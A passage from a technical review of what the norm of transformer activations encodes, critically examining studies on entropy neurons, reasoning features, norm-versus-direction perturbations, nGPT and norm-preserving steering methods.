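The neuron is also active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues made 100 different sequences of 200 tokens, each consisting of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 again. GPT-2 Small detects the repetition partly through induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Entropy and loss both fall in the second half. When the researchers capped the strongest entropy neuron's activity at its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to a further 70%.

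They then switched off induction heads by making them attend only to the first token. Switching off one head considerably reduced the entropy neuron's activity, and switching off three brought it close to its level in the first half. The neuron thus seems to respond to a signal that the model has detected a repetition, and to limit the high confidence that follows.

This makes it hard to infer entropy from the norm. At any one token, lengthening the unread part raises entropy. But the neuron is most active where entropy is low, because the model would otherwise be overconfident there. If its activity makes the final activation longer on repeated text, longer activations will go with lower entropy when we compare repeated and new text. Similarly, people who take more medicine are often sicker than people who take less, even if the medicine works.

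A neuron can also shorten the activation and sharpen the prediction, because its output can cancel some of the unread part if that part already points the opposite way. This may be why limiting two of the other entropy neurons on repeated text slightly increased entropy.

### The theorem about reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that the norm of an activation measures how intensely a model is reasoning. Their evidence comes from Qwen3 models, Llama models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and a few other families.

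They first trained an SAE on each layer. For each problem, they had the model write one response with step-by-step reasoning and one attempting a direct answer. They labeled the SAE features whose average activity increased most from the direct responses to the reasoning responses "reasoning features". In the Qwen3 models, the activity of the top five and the norm both rose sharply over the last quarter of the layers.

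The theorem connects the two. It rests on four assumptions:

- The SAE's feature directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other.
- The SAE rebuilds activations accurately.
- The average activation of a reasoning response equals that of a direct answer plus a reasoning component, nearly at right angles to the rest.
- The SAE's features divide into one set for reasoning and another for everything else.

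Let Δ be the squared norm of the average activation in the reasoning response minus the same quantity for the direct answer. The theorem states that the total increase in the activity of the reasoning features lies between

c₁ √(Δ − ε) and c₂ √(Δ + ε),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and ε collects the approximation errors.

If the shared component b and the reasoning component r are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives ‖b + r‖² = ‖b‖² + ‖r‖². More activity in the reasoning features means a larger r, and so a longer average activation. Zhang and colleagues measured norms of 186.1 for b and 116.9 for r, with a cosine similarity of 0.057, in the last quarter of the layers of two models. With these values, adding r makes the average activation about 21% longer, with a norm of 225.

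This argument is not specific to reasoning, because any component that a response adds at right angles to the rest makes the average longer. If a model wrote the same answer in rhyme, and rhyming added such a component, the theorem would also apply to "rhyming features". The theorem therefore explains how reasoning could lengthen an activation, but it does not justify treating a long activation as a sign of reasoning.

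The theorem is also about the norm of an average, while the paper's graphs mostly show averages of norms. As with BERT's sentence vectors, an average is longer when the activations being averaged point in more similar directions, so Δ could be above zero even if every token in both responses had the same norm.

The bounds are also loose, because the upper one grows with the square root of the number of active reasoning features. If all 668 that the paper identifies were active, the upper bound would be about 26 times the lower one. The average overlap between feature directions is only 0.0173, but if 100 features were equally active and all their overlaps were positive, the cross terms that the proof treats as a small error would be 1.7 times as large as the sum it keeps.

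### Comparing layers and comparing tokens

Zhang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have exactly the same order. Across all layers, the correlation between the norm and the activity of the reasoning features was between 0.84 and 0.88 in four models.

Growth with depth could produce most of this. Suppose the norms at five successive layers were 10, 11, 13, 20 and 40, and a feature's activity at those layers was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation would be 1 even if the norm and the feature's activity were unrelated within each layer.

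One of the paper's own comparisons fits this explanation. The entropy of a prediction read from each layer's activation usually falls with depth as the model settles on an answer. Its correlation with the reasoning features was between −0.62 and −0.72. We should expect a negative correlation between a quantity that falls with depth and one that rises, but Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the norm is the better measure.

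They also report that the late rise in the norm persisted when they changed the SAE's size, training and sparsity. This provides little evidence about the connection, since the norm of an activation does not depend on the SAE.

Comparing reasoning responses with direct answers at the same layer controls for depth. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, norms were consistently larger in the reasoning responses, and in Qwen3-4B the difference grew towards the last layers. This is better evidence that something about reasoning responses is associated with larger norms. But the responses also differ in length, vocabulary and style, so the comparison cannot show which difference accounts for the larger norms.

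The correlation with output entropy is also harder to attribute to depth. A token's output entropy is the same whichever layer we take the norm from, so a rise in the norm from layer to layer cannot create the correlation. Zhang and colleagues found correlations between 0.52 and 0.67 over the last quarter of the layers, so larger norms went with less certain predictions. They interpret this as support for their claim because earlier research found that high-entropy tokens often mark the points where a chain of reasoning could take several paths.

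Connecting words such as "if", "but" and "so" often occur at these points. These words dominate a display of large-norm tokens in the last layers of Qwen3-8B, but the display sums the norms of all occurrences of a word, so common words would stand out even if their norms were average. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mathematical symbols and fragments of notation still dominate the display at layer 75, and connecting words become prominent only at the end of the network.

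The norm could thus depend on the type of word, and correlate with entropy and reasoning because of where such words occur. Comparing the norm for the same word at the same layer, when entropy is high and when it is low, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Why the sign matters

Zhang and colleagues suggest why training would produce large norms at important tokens. In image classifiers, familiar images often produce longer final vectors, because lengthening the vector is one way to increase the score of the correct class. They argue that tokens where the model must clearly separate the correct continuation from the others should have large norms for the same reason.

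This does not carry over directly to a pre-norm language model, where lengthening the whole final activation leaves every logit unchanged. The gradient in their derivation leaves out the final normalisation. When it is included, and ignoring the small constant ε in RMSNorm, the gradient is at right angles to the final activation, because scaling the activation does not change the loss. Training therefore does not directly push the final activation as a whole to get longer.

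The sign of the relationship is also a problem for reading the norm as confidence, because longer vectors go with more confident predictions in the image classifiers but less confident ones in the language models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large norm may reflect how hard a token was to learn, since difficult tokens receive larger corrections during training. That could explain the sign, but they do not test it by following tokens through training.

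Entropy neurons are another possible explanation. They raise entropy by increasing the activation's norm, so they could create a positive correlation between norm and entropy. This is only an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. Stolfo and colleagues did not study Qwen3, and the neurons they studied are in the final layer, while the correlation covers the whole last quarter of the network, most of which comes before that layer. Also, the strongest entropy neuron is especially active on repeated text, where entropy is low, which would work against a positive correlation.

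### Suppressing tokens with large norms

In the last quarter of the layers, Zhang and colleagues also multiplied activations with unusually large norms by 0.1, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to randomly chosen tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The percentage of activations suppressed is per layer.

| Model | Suppressed per layer | No suppression | Large norms | Random tokens |
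|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 90.0% | 48.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 96.1% | 33.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama 8B (distilled) | 5% | 88.3% | 80.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama 70B (distilled) | 5% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 88.9% |

Suppressing large norms did more damage than random suppression in every row. One example in the appendix is a problem about dividing a sum of money among three friends. With random suppression at 271 of 2,048 tokens, the model mixed languages and broke words apart, but it still reached the correct total of $120. When large norms were suppressed at 91 tokens, the model restated part of the problem and then produced fragments.

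The experiment shows that tokens with large norms matter more, on average, than random ones, but not that they matter because of their norms. Multiplying an activation by 0.1 makes all later updates at that position ten times larger relative to the activation, so they overwrite much of its content. If large norms tend to occur at tokens where the model chooses its next step, overwriting the activations there will do more damage even if the model never uses their norms.

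The geometry supports this reading. Suppose an ordinary activation has norm 400, an unusually long one has norm 600, and the next update has length 40 and is at right angles to both. If suppression shortens the activations to 40 and 60, the update turns the ordinary one by 45° and the long one by only 34°. The update overwrites less of the long activation, yet suppressing long activations does more harm. This suggests that their content is more important, or that other tokens depend on it more.

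A fairer test would compare tokens of similar type and entropy but different norms. Researchers could also reduce each unusually large norm to the layer's average, which would remove the excess without making the activation ten times shorter.

When 5% of activations are randomly suppressed, independently at each of nine layers, about 37% of tokens lose most of their length at least once. This helps explain why random suppression harmed Qwen3-14B so much at a rate that sounds low.

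### Using large norms to improve answers

If large norms mark important steps, they might show where extra computation would help. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to use them, none of which requires further training. The first passes an activation with an unusually large norm through the same layer again. The second adds an earlier activation that has a large norm and points in a similar direction. The third generates several answers and chooses one by a score based on norms.

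Across the main models and tests, the average relative gain was 4.51%, and 9.13% on difficult tasks such as the AIME mathematics competition. Extra passes raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2024 AIME from 60.0% to 70.0%, a relative gain of 16.7%. Averaged over eight runs, that is three more correct answers out of 30. On GSM8K, extra passes raised the model's score only from 95.4% to 95.5%.

Both methods change the activation's direction as well as its norm, so they do not isolate the effect of the norm. An extra pass through a layer adds new updates, and adding an earlier activation also adds the information that activation carries. Multiplying the activation by a constant would directly test whether a larger norm improves reasoning.

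The gains could still show that the norm is a good indicator of where an intervention will help. On Qwen3-4B, steering based on norms scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 65.0% for steering based on SAE features and 56.7% for steering based on output entropy or token probabilities. On the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering based on norms scored 51.7% and steering based on SAE features scored 53.3%. Norms therefore did about as well as SAE features in these tests and required much less computation, but differences of one or two AIME problems are too small to rank the methods.

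The main text's score for choosing among answers adds up the norms of all the tokens in an answer, so it favours long answers. At a single layer, an answer of 2,000 tokens with an average norm of 200 scores 400,000, while one of 1,000 tokens with an average norm of 300 scores 300,000. The appendix describes versions based on peaks in the norm, including one that divides by the number of tokens, and reports that the exact formula makes little difference. Answer length is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gains, though it may explain some of those from the summed version.

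Response length also affects comparisons between tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that total norms were two to three times as large on AIME and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as on school-level maths. They attribute this mainly to longer responses. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's depends less on response length, and it was also highest on these two tests.

Peaks in the norm, by contrast, were higher but rarer in mathematical tasks than in tasks that rely on knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for the norm. Their interventions also made models worse at recalling facts. Extra passes lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 28.8% to 25.2%. The researchers suggest that overthinking may be the cause.

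### Confidence as a direction

Research on the confidence that models state in words has looked for directions in activation space that represent it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models each question 50 times and recorded how often the answer was right. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

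Another probe predicted how confident the model would say it was. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. A model can therefore contain good information about whether it will be right but state a confidence that hardly reflects it. This makes a single measure of confidence unlikely, because one number such as the norm cannot track two quantities that vary independently.

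Miao and Ungar also changed the stated confidence by steering. They scaled the confidence direction to the layer's average norm, multiplied it by a strength α, and added the result to the activation. On maths problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 64.7% without steering. It rose to 99.0% with α = 0.75 and fell to 23.1% with α = −0.75.

These opposite effects help to rule out the norm as the cause. If the steering vector is at right angles to an activation of average norm, adding it with a strength of 0.75 or −0.75 makes the activation 25% longer either way. Both additions also turn the activation by 37°, but in opposite directions. Stated confidence rose in one case and fell in the other, so the change in length cannot explain both. Real activations may not be exactly at right angles to the steering vector, and then the two lengths would differ somewhat.

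The information that controls stated confidence is also found at particular positions in the text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B general-knowledge questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence. Steering worked best at the line break after the answer, around layers 21 to 25. It also worked at the colon just before the rating, but in later layers, around 30 to 35. The model thus seems to evaluate its answer before it reaches the point where it must give a rating.

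One experiment tested whether the activation at the line break encoded more than the content of the answer by replacing it with the activation from another question. Activations from low-confidence answers lowered the rating of high-confidence ones, and the reverse replacement raised the rating of low-confidence answers. Replacements between answers with similar confidence caused no such shift. Each replacement changed both the norm and the direction, so this experiment alone does not show which was responsible. Exchanging only the norms at the line break would show whether the norm was.

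A fair test of whether the norm predicts correct answers would also fix the layer and the position. The activations that Miao and Ungar used are well suited to this because they come from the same place in every prompt. Training a predictor on only their norms would allow a direct comparison with the probe that reached a correlation of 0.80. There is little reason to expect a strong result, since Aparin and Gaintseva's norm-only probes were barely better than guessing on TruthfulQA. But those probes classified answers supplied by the dataset, which is different from predicting a model's chance of answering a question correctly.

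## How much does the output change when the norm is altered and the direction is kept?

Changing an activation's norm usually alters a model's predictions less than changing its direction. In Pythia-410M, small random changes in norm at eight layers added 0.009 to the loss, while rotations of the same size added 0.368. But larger changes in norm make predictions substantially worse. Published ratios between the two effects range from 0.2 to 2,560, partly because several experiments moved activations much further when they changed the direction than when they changed the norm.

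### Perturbations of equal size

A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, so Vardhan and Teja chose the scaling factor α and the angle θ that each move an activation the same distance δ:

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖ and θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

For an activation of norm 20, a distance of 1 means scaling by 0.95 or 1.05, or rotating by 2.9°.

Vardhan and Teja perturbed the activations at every token position at each of layers 8 to 15 in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten an activation, and rotated activations in random directions. They measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and tested subject–verb agreement on 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Without perturbation, the loss was 4.107 and agreement accuracy was 89.5%. The results are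 averages over five random seeds.

| Distance δ | Loss added by scaling | Loss added by rotation | Ratio | Accuracy after scaling | Accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | – | – |

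The ratio changes with δ because the damage from scaling and the damage from rotation grow at different rates. Doubling δ from 1 to 2 multiplies the damage from scaling by 4.7 and the damage from rotation by 2.7. Beyond δ = 10, the damage from rotation barely grows. The loss can exceed the level of random guessing, although Vardhan and Teja suggest that a model cannot do worse than that. Giving all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of about 10.8, and the most strongly rotated model reached 11.9.

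The first row is probably the most relevant to ordinary text. When norms are between 15 and 25, moving the activation a distance of 1 along its own direction changes the norm by 4% to 7%, which is similar to the natural spread of norms at the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models. Random changes of that size hardly affected the loss, even when repeated at eight layers.

The last row does not isolate the effect of the norm. The method requires δ to be smaller than the norm, but δ is 20 in this row and the smallest norms at these layers are about 15. Shortening an activation of norm 15 by 20 multiplies it by −1/3, which reverses its direction.

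### Eight random rescalings in a row

The distances match for each single perturbation, but not for all eight together. At δ = 5, each rescaling adds 5 to the norm or subtracts 5 from it. If the signs are independent and we ignore the layers' own updates, the norm follows a random walk and ends an average of 10.9 from its starting value after eight steps. Vardhan and Teja measured an average distance of 12.7 from the unperturbed activation at layer 15, which is fairly close to this estimate.

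A random walk that starts at a norm of 20 has an 18% chance of reaching zero within eight steps of size 5. The chance is 29% from a norm of 15 and 7% from a norm of 25. A position that reaches zero has lost everything it had stored. Real updates would change these figures, but repeated rescaling probably leaves many positions almost intact and nearly erases a few. The average loss increase of 0.7 could come largely from those few.

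At δ = 5, each rotation turns an activation of norm 20 by 14.4°. Eight rotations in unrelated directions would together turn it by about 39° and move it by 13.4. The measured distance at layer 15 was 35.9, slightly more than the distance between two unrelated activations of norm 25. Later layers must therefore have added most of the difference by responding to the changed directions, unless a few positions with very large norms dominate the average. By the last layer, the distance was 123.8 after rotation and 38.9 after scaling.

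This growth partly explains why rotation does more damage, but it also means that the perturbations behind the final losses were equal only when they entered the network.

### Is it a double dissociation?

In Vardhan and Teja's experiments at δ = 5, scaling activations, which changes only their norm, lowered agreement accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while rotating them, which changes only their direction, lowered it by 1.6. But rotation added over five times as much loss as scaling. Vardhan and Teja claim that this pattern is similar to a double dissociation in neuropsychology, where one injury impairs the first of two abilities more than the second and another injury does the reverse. Neuropsychologists take a double dissociation as evidence that the abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms.

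A model can still pass the agreement test after a rotation that adds 3.8 to its loss, even though the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 43 on average. The loss compares the correct token with the whole vocabulary, while the agreement test compares only two sentences. If "run" falls from a probability of 10% to 0.23% and "runs" from 1% to 0.023%, the loss rises by 3.8, but "run" is still more likely than "runs".

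Random noise can produce this pattern if it affects both verb forms in nearly the same way. Suppose a rotation adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 to every logit. Some wrong tokens' logits rise a lot by chance, which raises the loss by about 3.6 when many tokens compete. If the noise were independent for "run" and "runs", it would reverse a lead of 3 for the correct form about one time in five. If the two forms shared 90% of the noise variance, it would do so less than 1% of the time. It is plausible that they share much of the noise, because the two words probably have similar unembedding vectors.

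At δ = 10, the rotated model had a loss of 11.2, which is worse than uniform guessing, but it still chose the correct sentence 77.1% of the time. The agreement test may therefore be insensitive to much of what rotation does, so this result does not show that grammar depends little on direction.

It is harder to explain why scaling hurts agreement so much. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes a word's depth in the syntax tree, because the two have a correlation of 0.142, but that accounts for only 2% of the variance. Scaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, which they take as support, but adding random noise to the norm would weaken its correlation with anything. In another of their tests, at layers 8, 12 and 16, the norm alone predicted a word's part of speech with about 19% to 20% accuracy, compared with about 79% to 83% for the direction alone and 16.7% for chance.

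The inverse-step-size account predicts some damage to agreement. To choose the right verb, the model must keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural while other updates arrive. If the norm at a position falls from 20 to 5, later updates count for four times as much and can overwrite that information. If it rises from 20 to 40, they count for half as much and may fail to add it. But the account applies to everything a position stores, so it does not explain why agreement should suffer more than other predictions. It also suggests that lengthening and shortening should do different kinds of harm. Reporting the two separately would test this, but Vardhan and Teja report only their average.

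The scoring method may also contribute. A sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the tokens both sentences share. If the experiment lengthened activations in one sentence and shortened them in the other, the shared words would receive different scores, and that difference could make the ungrammatical sentence score higher. Rotations might distort the comparison less because random rotations of the same size tend to do similar amounts of damage. Vardhan and Teja do not say whether both sentences in a pair received the same random changes. Applying identical changes to the shared beginning and comparing only the scores of the two verbs would remove the problem.

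The samples are also small. With 200 pairs, accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 1.6-point loss from rotation could be chance, but the 20.4-point loss from scaling is too large for that. The five seeds vary the perturbations but reuse the same sentences. The paper is a preprint and tests no grammatical phenomenon except agreement, so the crossover is better treated as a finding to replicate than as evidence that norm and direction have separate functions.

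### Repairing parts of the computation

Vardhan and Teja also tried to find how each perturbation does its damage. They stored some internal results from an unperturbed run of the model and inserted them into a perturbed run at δ = 5. In one experiment they inserted the outputs of the attention sublayers, and in the other the outputs of the LayerNorms in layers 8 to 15.

| Perturbation | Loss removed by restoring attention | Loss removed by restoring LayerNorm |
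|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| Scaling | 15.2% | 29.9% |

They conclude that damage to direction flows largely through attention and damage to the norm partly through LayerNorm. But the two repairs overlap. Restoring all the LayerNorm outputs gives each attention sublayer its correct input, and therefore its correct output, and also corrects the feed-forward updates. It should therefore repair everything in those layers that restoring attention repairs, and more, yet after rotation it helped only half as much as restoring attention did.

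This could happen if the feed-forward sublayers had been partly compensating for the rotation, since restoring their original updates would remove the compensation. Whatever the cause, the percentages do not divide the damage among separate routes.

The scaling result has a simpler explanation. Rescaling an activation changes LayerNorm's output only after the next update. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs corrects all the updates in these layers, but the model still adds them to activations that are too long or too short. The 70% of the damage that remains is consistent with the inverse-step-size account, in which correct updates combine with old content in the wrong proportions.

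### Different results in other models

At δ = 2, rotation added 56.8 times as much loss as scaling in Pythia-1.4B and 23.2 times as much in Pythia-410M. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may become more important as models grow. But they used the same distances for both models, and in Pythia-410M smaller changes gave higher ratios. If activations in the larger model are longer, δ = 2 is a smaller relative change there, which could explain some of the higher ratio.

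OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, had a ratio of 32.7 at δ = 2. However, restoring attention removed more of the damage from scaling (34.4%) than from rotation (27.0%), the opposite of what happened in Pythia.

In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, even the effect on loss reversed, with scaling doing about five times as much damage as rotation at δ = 2. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation is responsible. But RMSNorm removes the length of its input just as LayerNorm does, so it is not obvious why it would have this effect.

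The size of TinyLlama's activations could explain the reversal. Norms in Llama-type models can be small. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, for example, the typical norm is 6.3. If TinyLlama's activations had a norm of 2, scaling at δ = 2 would double half of them and set the other half to zero at the first perturbed layer, while rotation would turn each by 60°. Vardhan and Teja do not report TinyLlama's norms, so this is a guess. Repeating the experiment with δ set to a fixed fraction of each activation's norm would show whether it is correct.

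### Exchanging norms and directions between tokens

Results from another RMSNorm model, Qwen3-8B, are also evidence against the idea that RMSNorm makes the norm more important than direction. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the norms or the directions of random pairs of tokens. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also defines a word's information gain. For example, the KL divergence is 0.37 if two tokens go from probabilities of 90% and 10% to 50% each.

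Naihin and Stambler report in their main text that exchanging directions changed the output 219 times as much as exchanging norms. The ratio grew with depth across layers 9, 18 and 27, from 87 to 2,560. They attribute the growth to there being fewer layers left, since a change in norm needs later updates to turn it into a change in direction.

These exchanges differ in size. Suppose two activations have norms 100 and 110 and are 80° apart. Giving the first the norm of the second moves it a distance of 10, while giving it the direction of the second moves it about 129. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so this thirteenfold difference could by itself produce a ratio of KL divergences of about 165. This estimate is rough because the square rule does not hold for a change as large as 80°, but it shows that a ratio in the hundreds does not necessarily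 mean that the network is hundreds of times more sensitive to direction than to norm.

The exchange is useful in practice because it uses norms and directions that occur in real text. Swapping the norms of two ordinary tokens usually changes the output far less than swapping their directions, partly because the norms vary so little.

In a second experiment, with larger changes in norm, Naihin and Stambler compared multiplying one token's norm by factors between 0.5 and 5 with replacing its direction with a random one, which destroys its content. The random direction changed the output 2.2 times as much as rescaling did at layer 9, 3.5 times as much at layer 18 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the replacement moves an activation of norm 100 by about 141. Halving the norm moves it by 50, and multiplying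 the norm by 5 moves it by 400.

Large changes in norm can thus do nearly half as much damage at layer 9 as erasing the token's content. This fits the inverse-step-size account, because many updates come after layer 9. Given this damage, the much larger ratios from the exchange experiment are a poor basis for claiming that the norm doesn't affect a model's output.

### Scrambling or halving most of the activation

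*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares the direction and norm of activations in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first set aside each activation's components along the direction that most directly raises the predicted token's logit and along up to 28 directions in which the prompts differ most. The rest, which Guda calls the complement, spans thousands of dimensions.

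One intervention scrambled the complement by shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which keeps its norm. The other halved the complement's norm and kept its direction. About an eighth of the way through the network, scrambling changed the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 2.846, about 60 times the 0.047 from halving.

When the models continued 84 varied prompts, 38.8% of the continuations were identical to the originals after Guda halved the complement, compared with 6.1% after scrambling it. Halving left more continuations unchanged than scrambling in every model, and it also did so when Guda intervened about 70% of the way through the network. Most of the changed continuations were still coherent.

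The two interventions move the complement by different distances, although Guda describes them as matched. A scrambled vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so scrambling a complement of length 20 moves it by about 28, while halving it moves it by 10. A rotation of 29° would also have moved it by 10. The larger distance may explain part of the sixtyfold difference, but under the square rule it would account for a factor of only about 8.

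Halving the complement also changes the direction of the whole activation, because the part that Guda set aside keeps its length. If that part has length 5 and the complement has length 20, halving the complement turns the activation by 12.5°. Some of the effect of halving could come from this change in direction.

Rotations can also differ greatly in their effects. Guda took the component of the activation along the few directions in which prompts differ most and randomly rotated it early in the network, by an average of 102°. This changed the next-token probabilities by only 0.052, about as much as halving the rest of the activation. In eight of the ten models, later layers brought the component back to within 2° of its original direction. So a model can recover from a large rotation if the rotation affects only a few dimensions and enough layers remain.

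Guda expected direction to matter more than norm because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces have nearly equal lengths. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, norms would vary by only about 1.1%. But the last-token norms that Aparin and Gaintseva measured in Llama and Qwen models varied by 6% to 9%, so real activations vary more in length than such random vectors would. Even if the norms varied little, those small differences could still affect the output.

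### Training a model with activations of length 1

Another way to ask whether transformers need the norm is to train one without it. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, designed a transformer that rescales each token's activation to length 1 after every update. It also rescales the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length 1 after every training step. Each sublayer's output u, also scaled to length 1, suggests a new position for the activation h, which then moves part of the way there:

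h ← Norm(h + a ⊙ (u − h)).

Here Norm scales its input to length 1, and a is a learned vector of step sizes, one per coordinate. If every entry of a is 0.05, the initial value, and u is perpendicular to h, the activation turns by 3°. In an ordinary pre-norm transformer, the size of the turn depends partly on the token's norm, whereas in nGPT all tokens at a given sublayer use the same learned step sizes.

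Without the lengths, nGPT needs other scaling factors. Attention compares queries, which encode what information to retrieve for a token, with keys. nGPT scales both to length 1, so it learns factors that control how sharply attention can focus. Other factors give the non-linear functions in the feed-forward sublayers inputs of a suitable size.

The logits need a learned scale too. Without one, they would lie between −1 and 1, and with 50,000 possible tokens, the correct token could get a probability of at most about 0.015%. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's logit by a learned factor. These factors are the same in every context, so any difference in the model's confidence from one prediction to the next still has to come from the activation's direction.

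Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on web text. To reach the same loss as ordinary transformers, nGPT needed about 4 times fewer training tokens with 1,000-token contexts, 10 times fewer with 4,000-token contexts and 20 times fewer with 8,000-token contexts. Each nGPT training step took 80% longer with 4,000-token contexts and 60% longer with 8,000-token contexts, so reaching the same loss would be about 5.6 times faster at 4,000 tokens and 12.5 times faster at 8,000.

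The later results are more modest. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) applied the method to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that combines attention with another kind of sequence layer. The model reached the same loss as its unnormalised counterpart with about half as many training tokens. Both researchers helped design nGPT, so this is not an independent replication. They also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and had too little computing power to test every change separately. The reduction in tokens therefore reflects the whole training recipe, and neither paper's main comparison shows how much of the benefit comes from fixing the length of activations.

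The follow-up also describes an 8-billion-parameter nGPT model trained on 4 trillion tokens. After an initial phase, the average factor on its logits grew with the logarithm of training time. Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out that the lengths of the unembedding's rows play the same role in an ordinary transformer. The factor thus replaces a scale that ordinary models store in their weights, rather than the norm of the final activation, which the last normalisation removes.

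nGPT shows that a language model can learn to work well without differences in norm between tokens. It does not show that existing models ignore those differences, because nGPT's weights developed under the constraint from the start. Pythia-410M developed without it, and its agreement accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1% when Vardhan and Teja repeatedly changed its norms by about a quarter.

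## Should steering and activation-reading tools preserve the norm?

Steering tools do not need to preserve the norm exactly. When researchers turn activations only slightly, holding the norm fixed or letting it rise by a fifth makes almost no difference. When they turn activations a long way, a larger norm does less damage to the model's predictions, though the damage is still severe. Tools that describe activations in words often rescale every activation to a standard norm first. These tools can still describe most of what the direction contains, but not, for example, how far fine-tuning has moved an activation.

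### What adding a vector does to an activation

Take truthfulness as the concept. To find a direction for it, researchers often average a model's activations on true answers, subtract the average on false answers, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result s. Additive steering replaces each activation h with

h + αs,

where the strength α is the same for every token. If r is the norm of h and c is the cosine of the angle between h and s, the new norm is

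√(r² + 2αrc + α²),

and the new cosine is rc + α divided by this norm. Since r and c differ between tokens, so do both changes. The table shows four activations before and after steering with α = 10.

| Norm before | Angle to s before | Norm after | Angle to s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60° | 26.5 | 40.9° |
| 20 | 90° | 22.4 | 63.4° |
| 20 | 120° | 17.3 | 90° |
| 10 | 90° | 14.1 | 45° |

The same addition lengthens the first activation by 32% but shortens the third by 13%, because the third pointed partly away from s and the addition cancelled that part. It turns the last activation further than the second because the last is shorter. So α alone does not determine how far steering turns a token's activation or how much it changes the activation's length.

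### Holding the norm fixed

One remedy is to add the vector and then rescale the result to the old norm:

r · (h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖.

The turn still varies between tokens, because this has the same direction as h + αs. Spherical steering sets the angle instead. Let v be the direction of the part of h at right angles to s, so that h = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·v). To give the activation a cosine of γ with s, replace it with

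r(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v).

Every token's activation then has the same cosine with s and keeps its own norm. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) uses a variant that turns h a fraction t of the way towards s. With t = 0.25, an activation 80° from s ends up 60° from it.

The case for rotation is partly practical. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) points out that norms grow with depth, so a steering coefficient α that works at one layer can be too weak or too strong at another, and a poor choice can make the text incoherent. An angle has a limited range and means the same at every layer. Vu and Nguyen also favor rotation because RMSNorm makes direction the main carrier of information for each sublayer. You et al. argue that additive steering changes the norm by an uncontrolled amount, which they expect to harm the model's text.

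The argument from RMSNorm does not favour preserving the norm, because the next sublayer receives the same input whether or not a researcher rescales h + αs. Vu and Nguyen themselves show that addition is equivalent to a rotation once the norm is fixed.

The practical argument for a fixed norm is stronger, but the tuning problem can also be solved without one. Miao and Ungar scaled the steering vector to the layer's average norm, which also makes α comparable between layers while letting each token's norm change.

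### Results for truthfulness and refusal

You et al. tested their method on TruthfulQA with multiple-choice questions and free-form answers. In the table, the multiple-choice score is the average of three measures. The last column is the share of free-form answers that judge models rated true, multiplied by the share they rated informative.

| Model | Steering | Multiple choice | True × informative |
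|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Additive | 40.5% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Spherical | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 39.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Additive | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Spherical | 51.6% | 77.8% |

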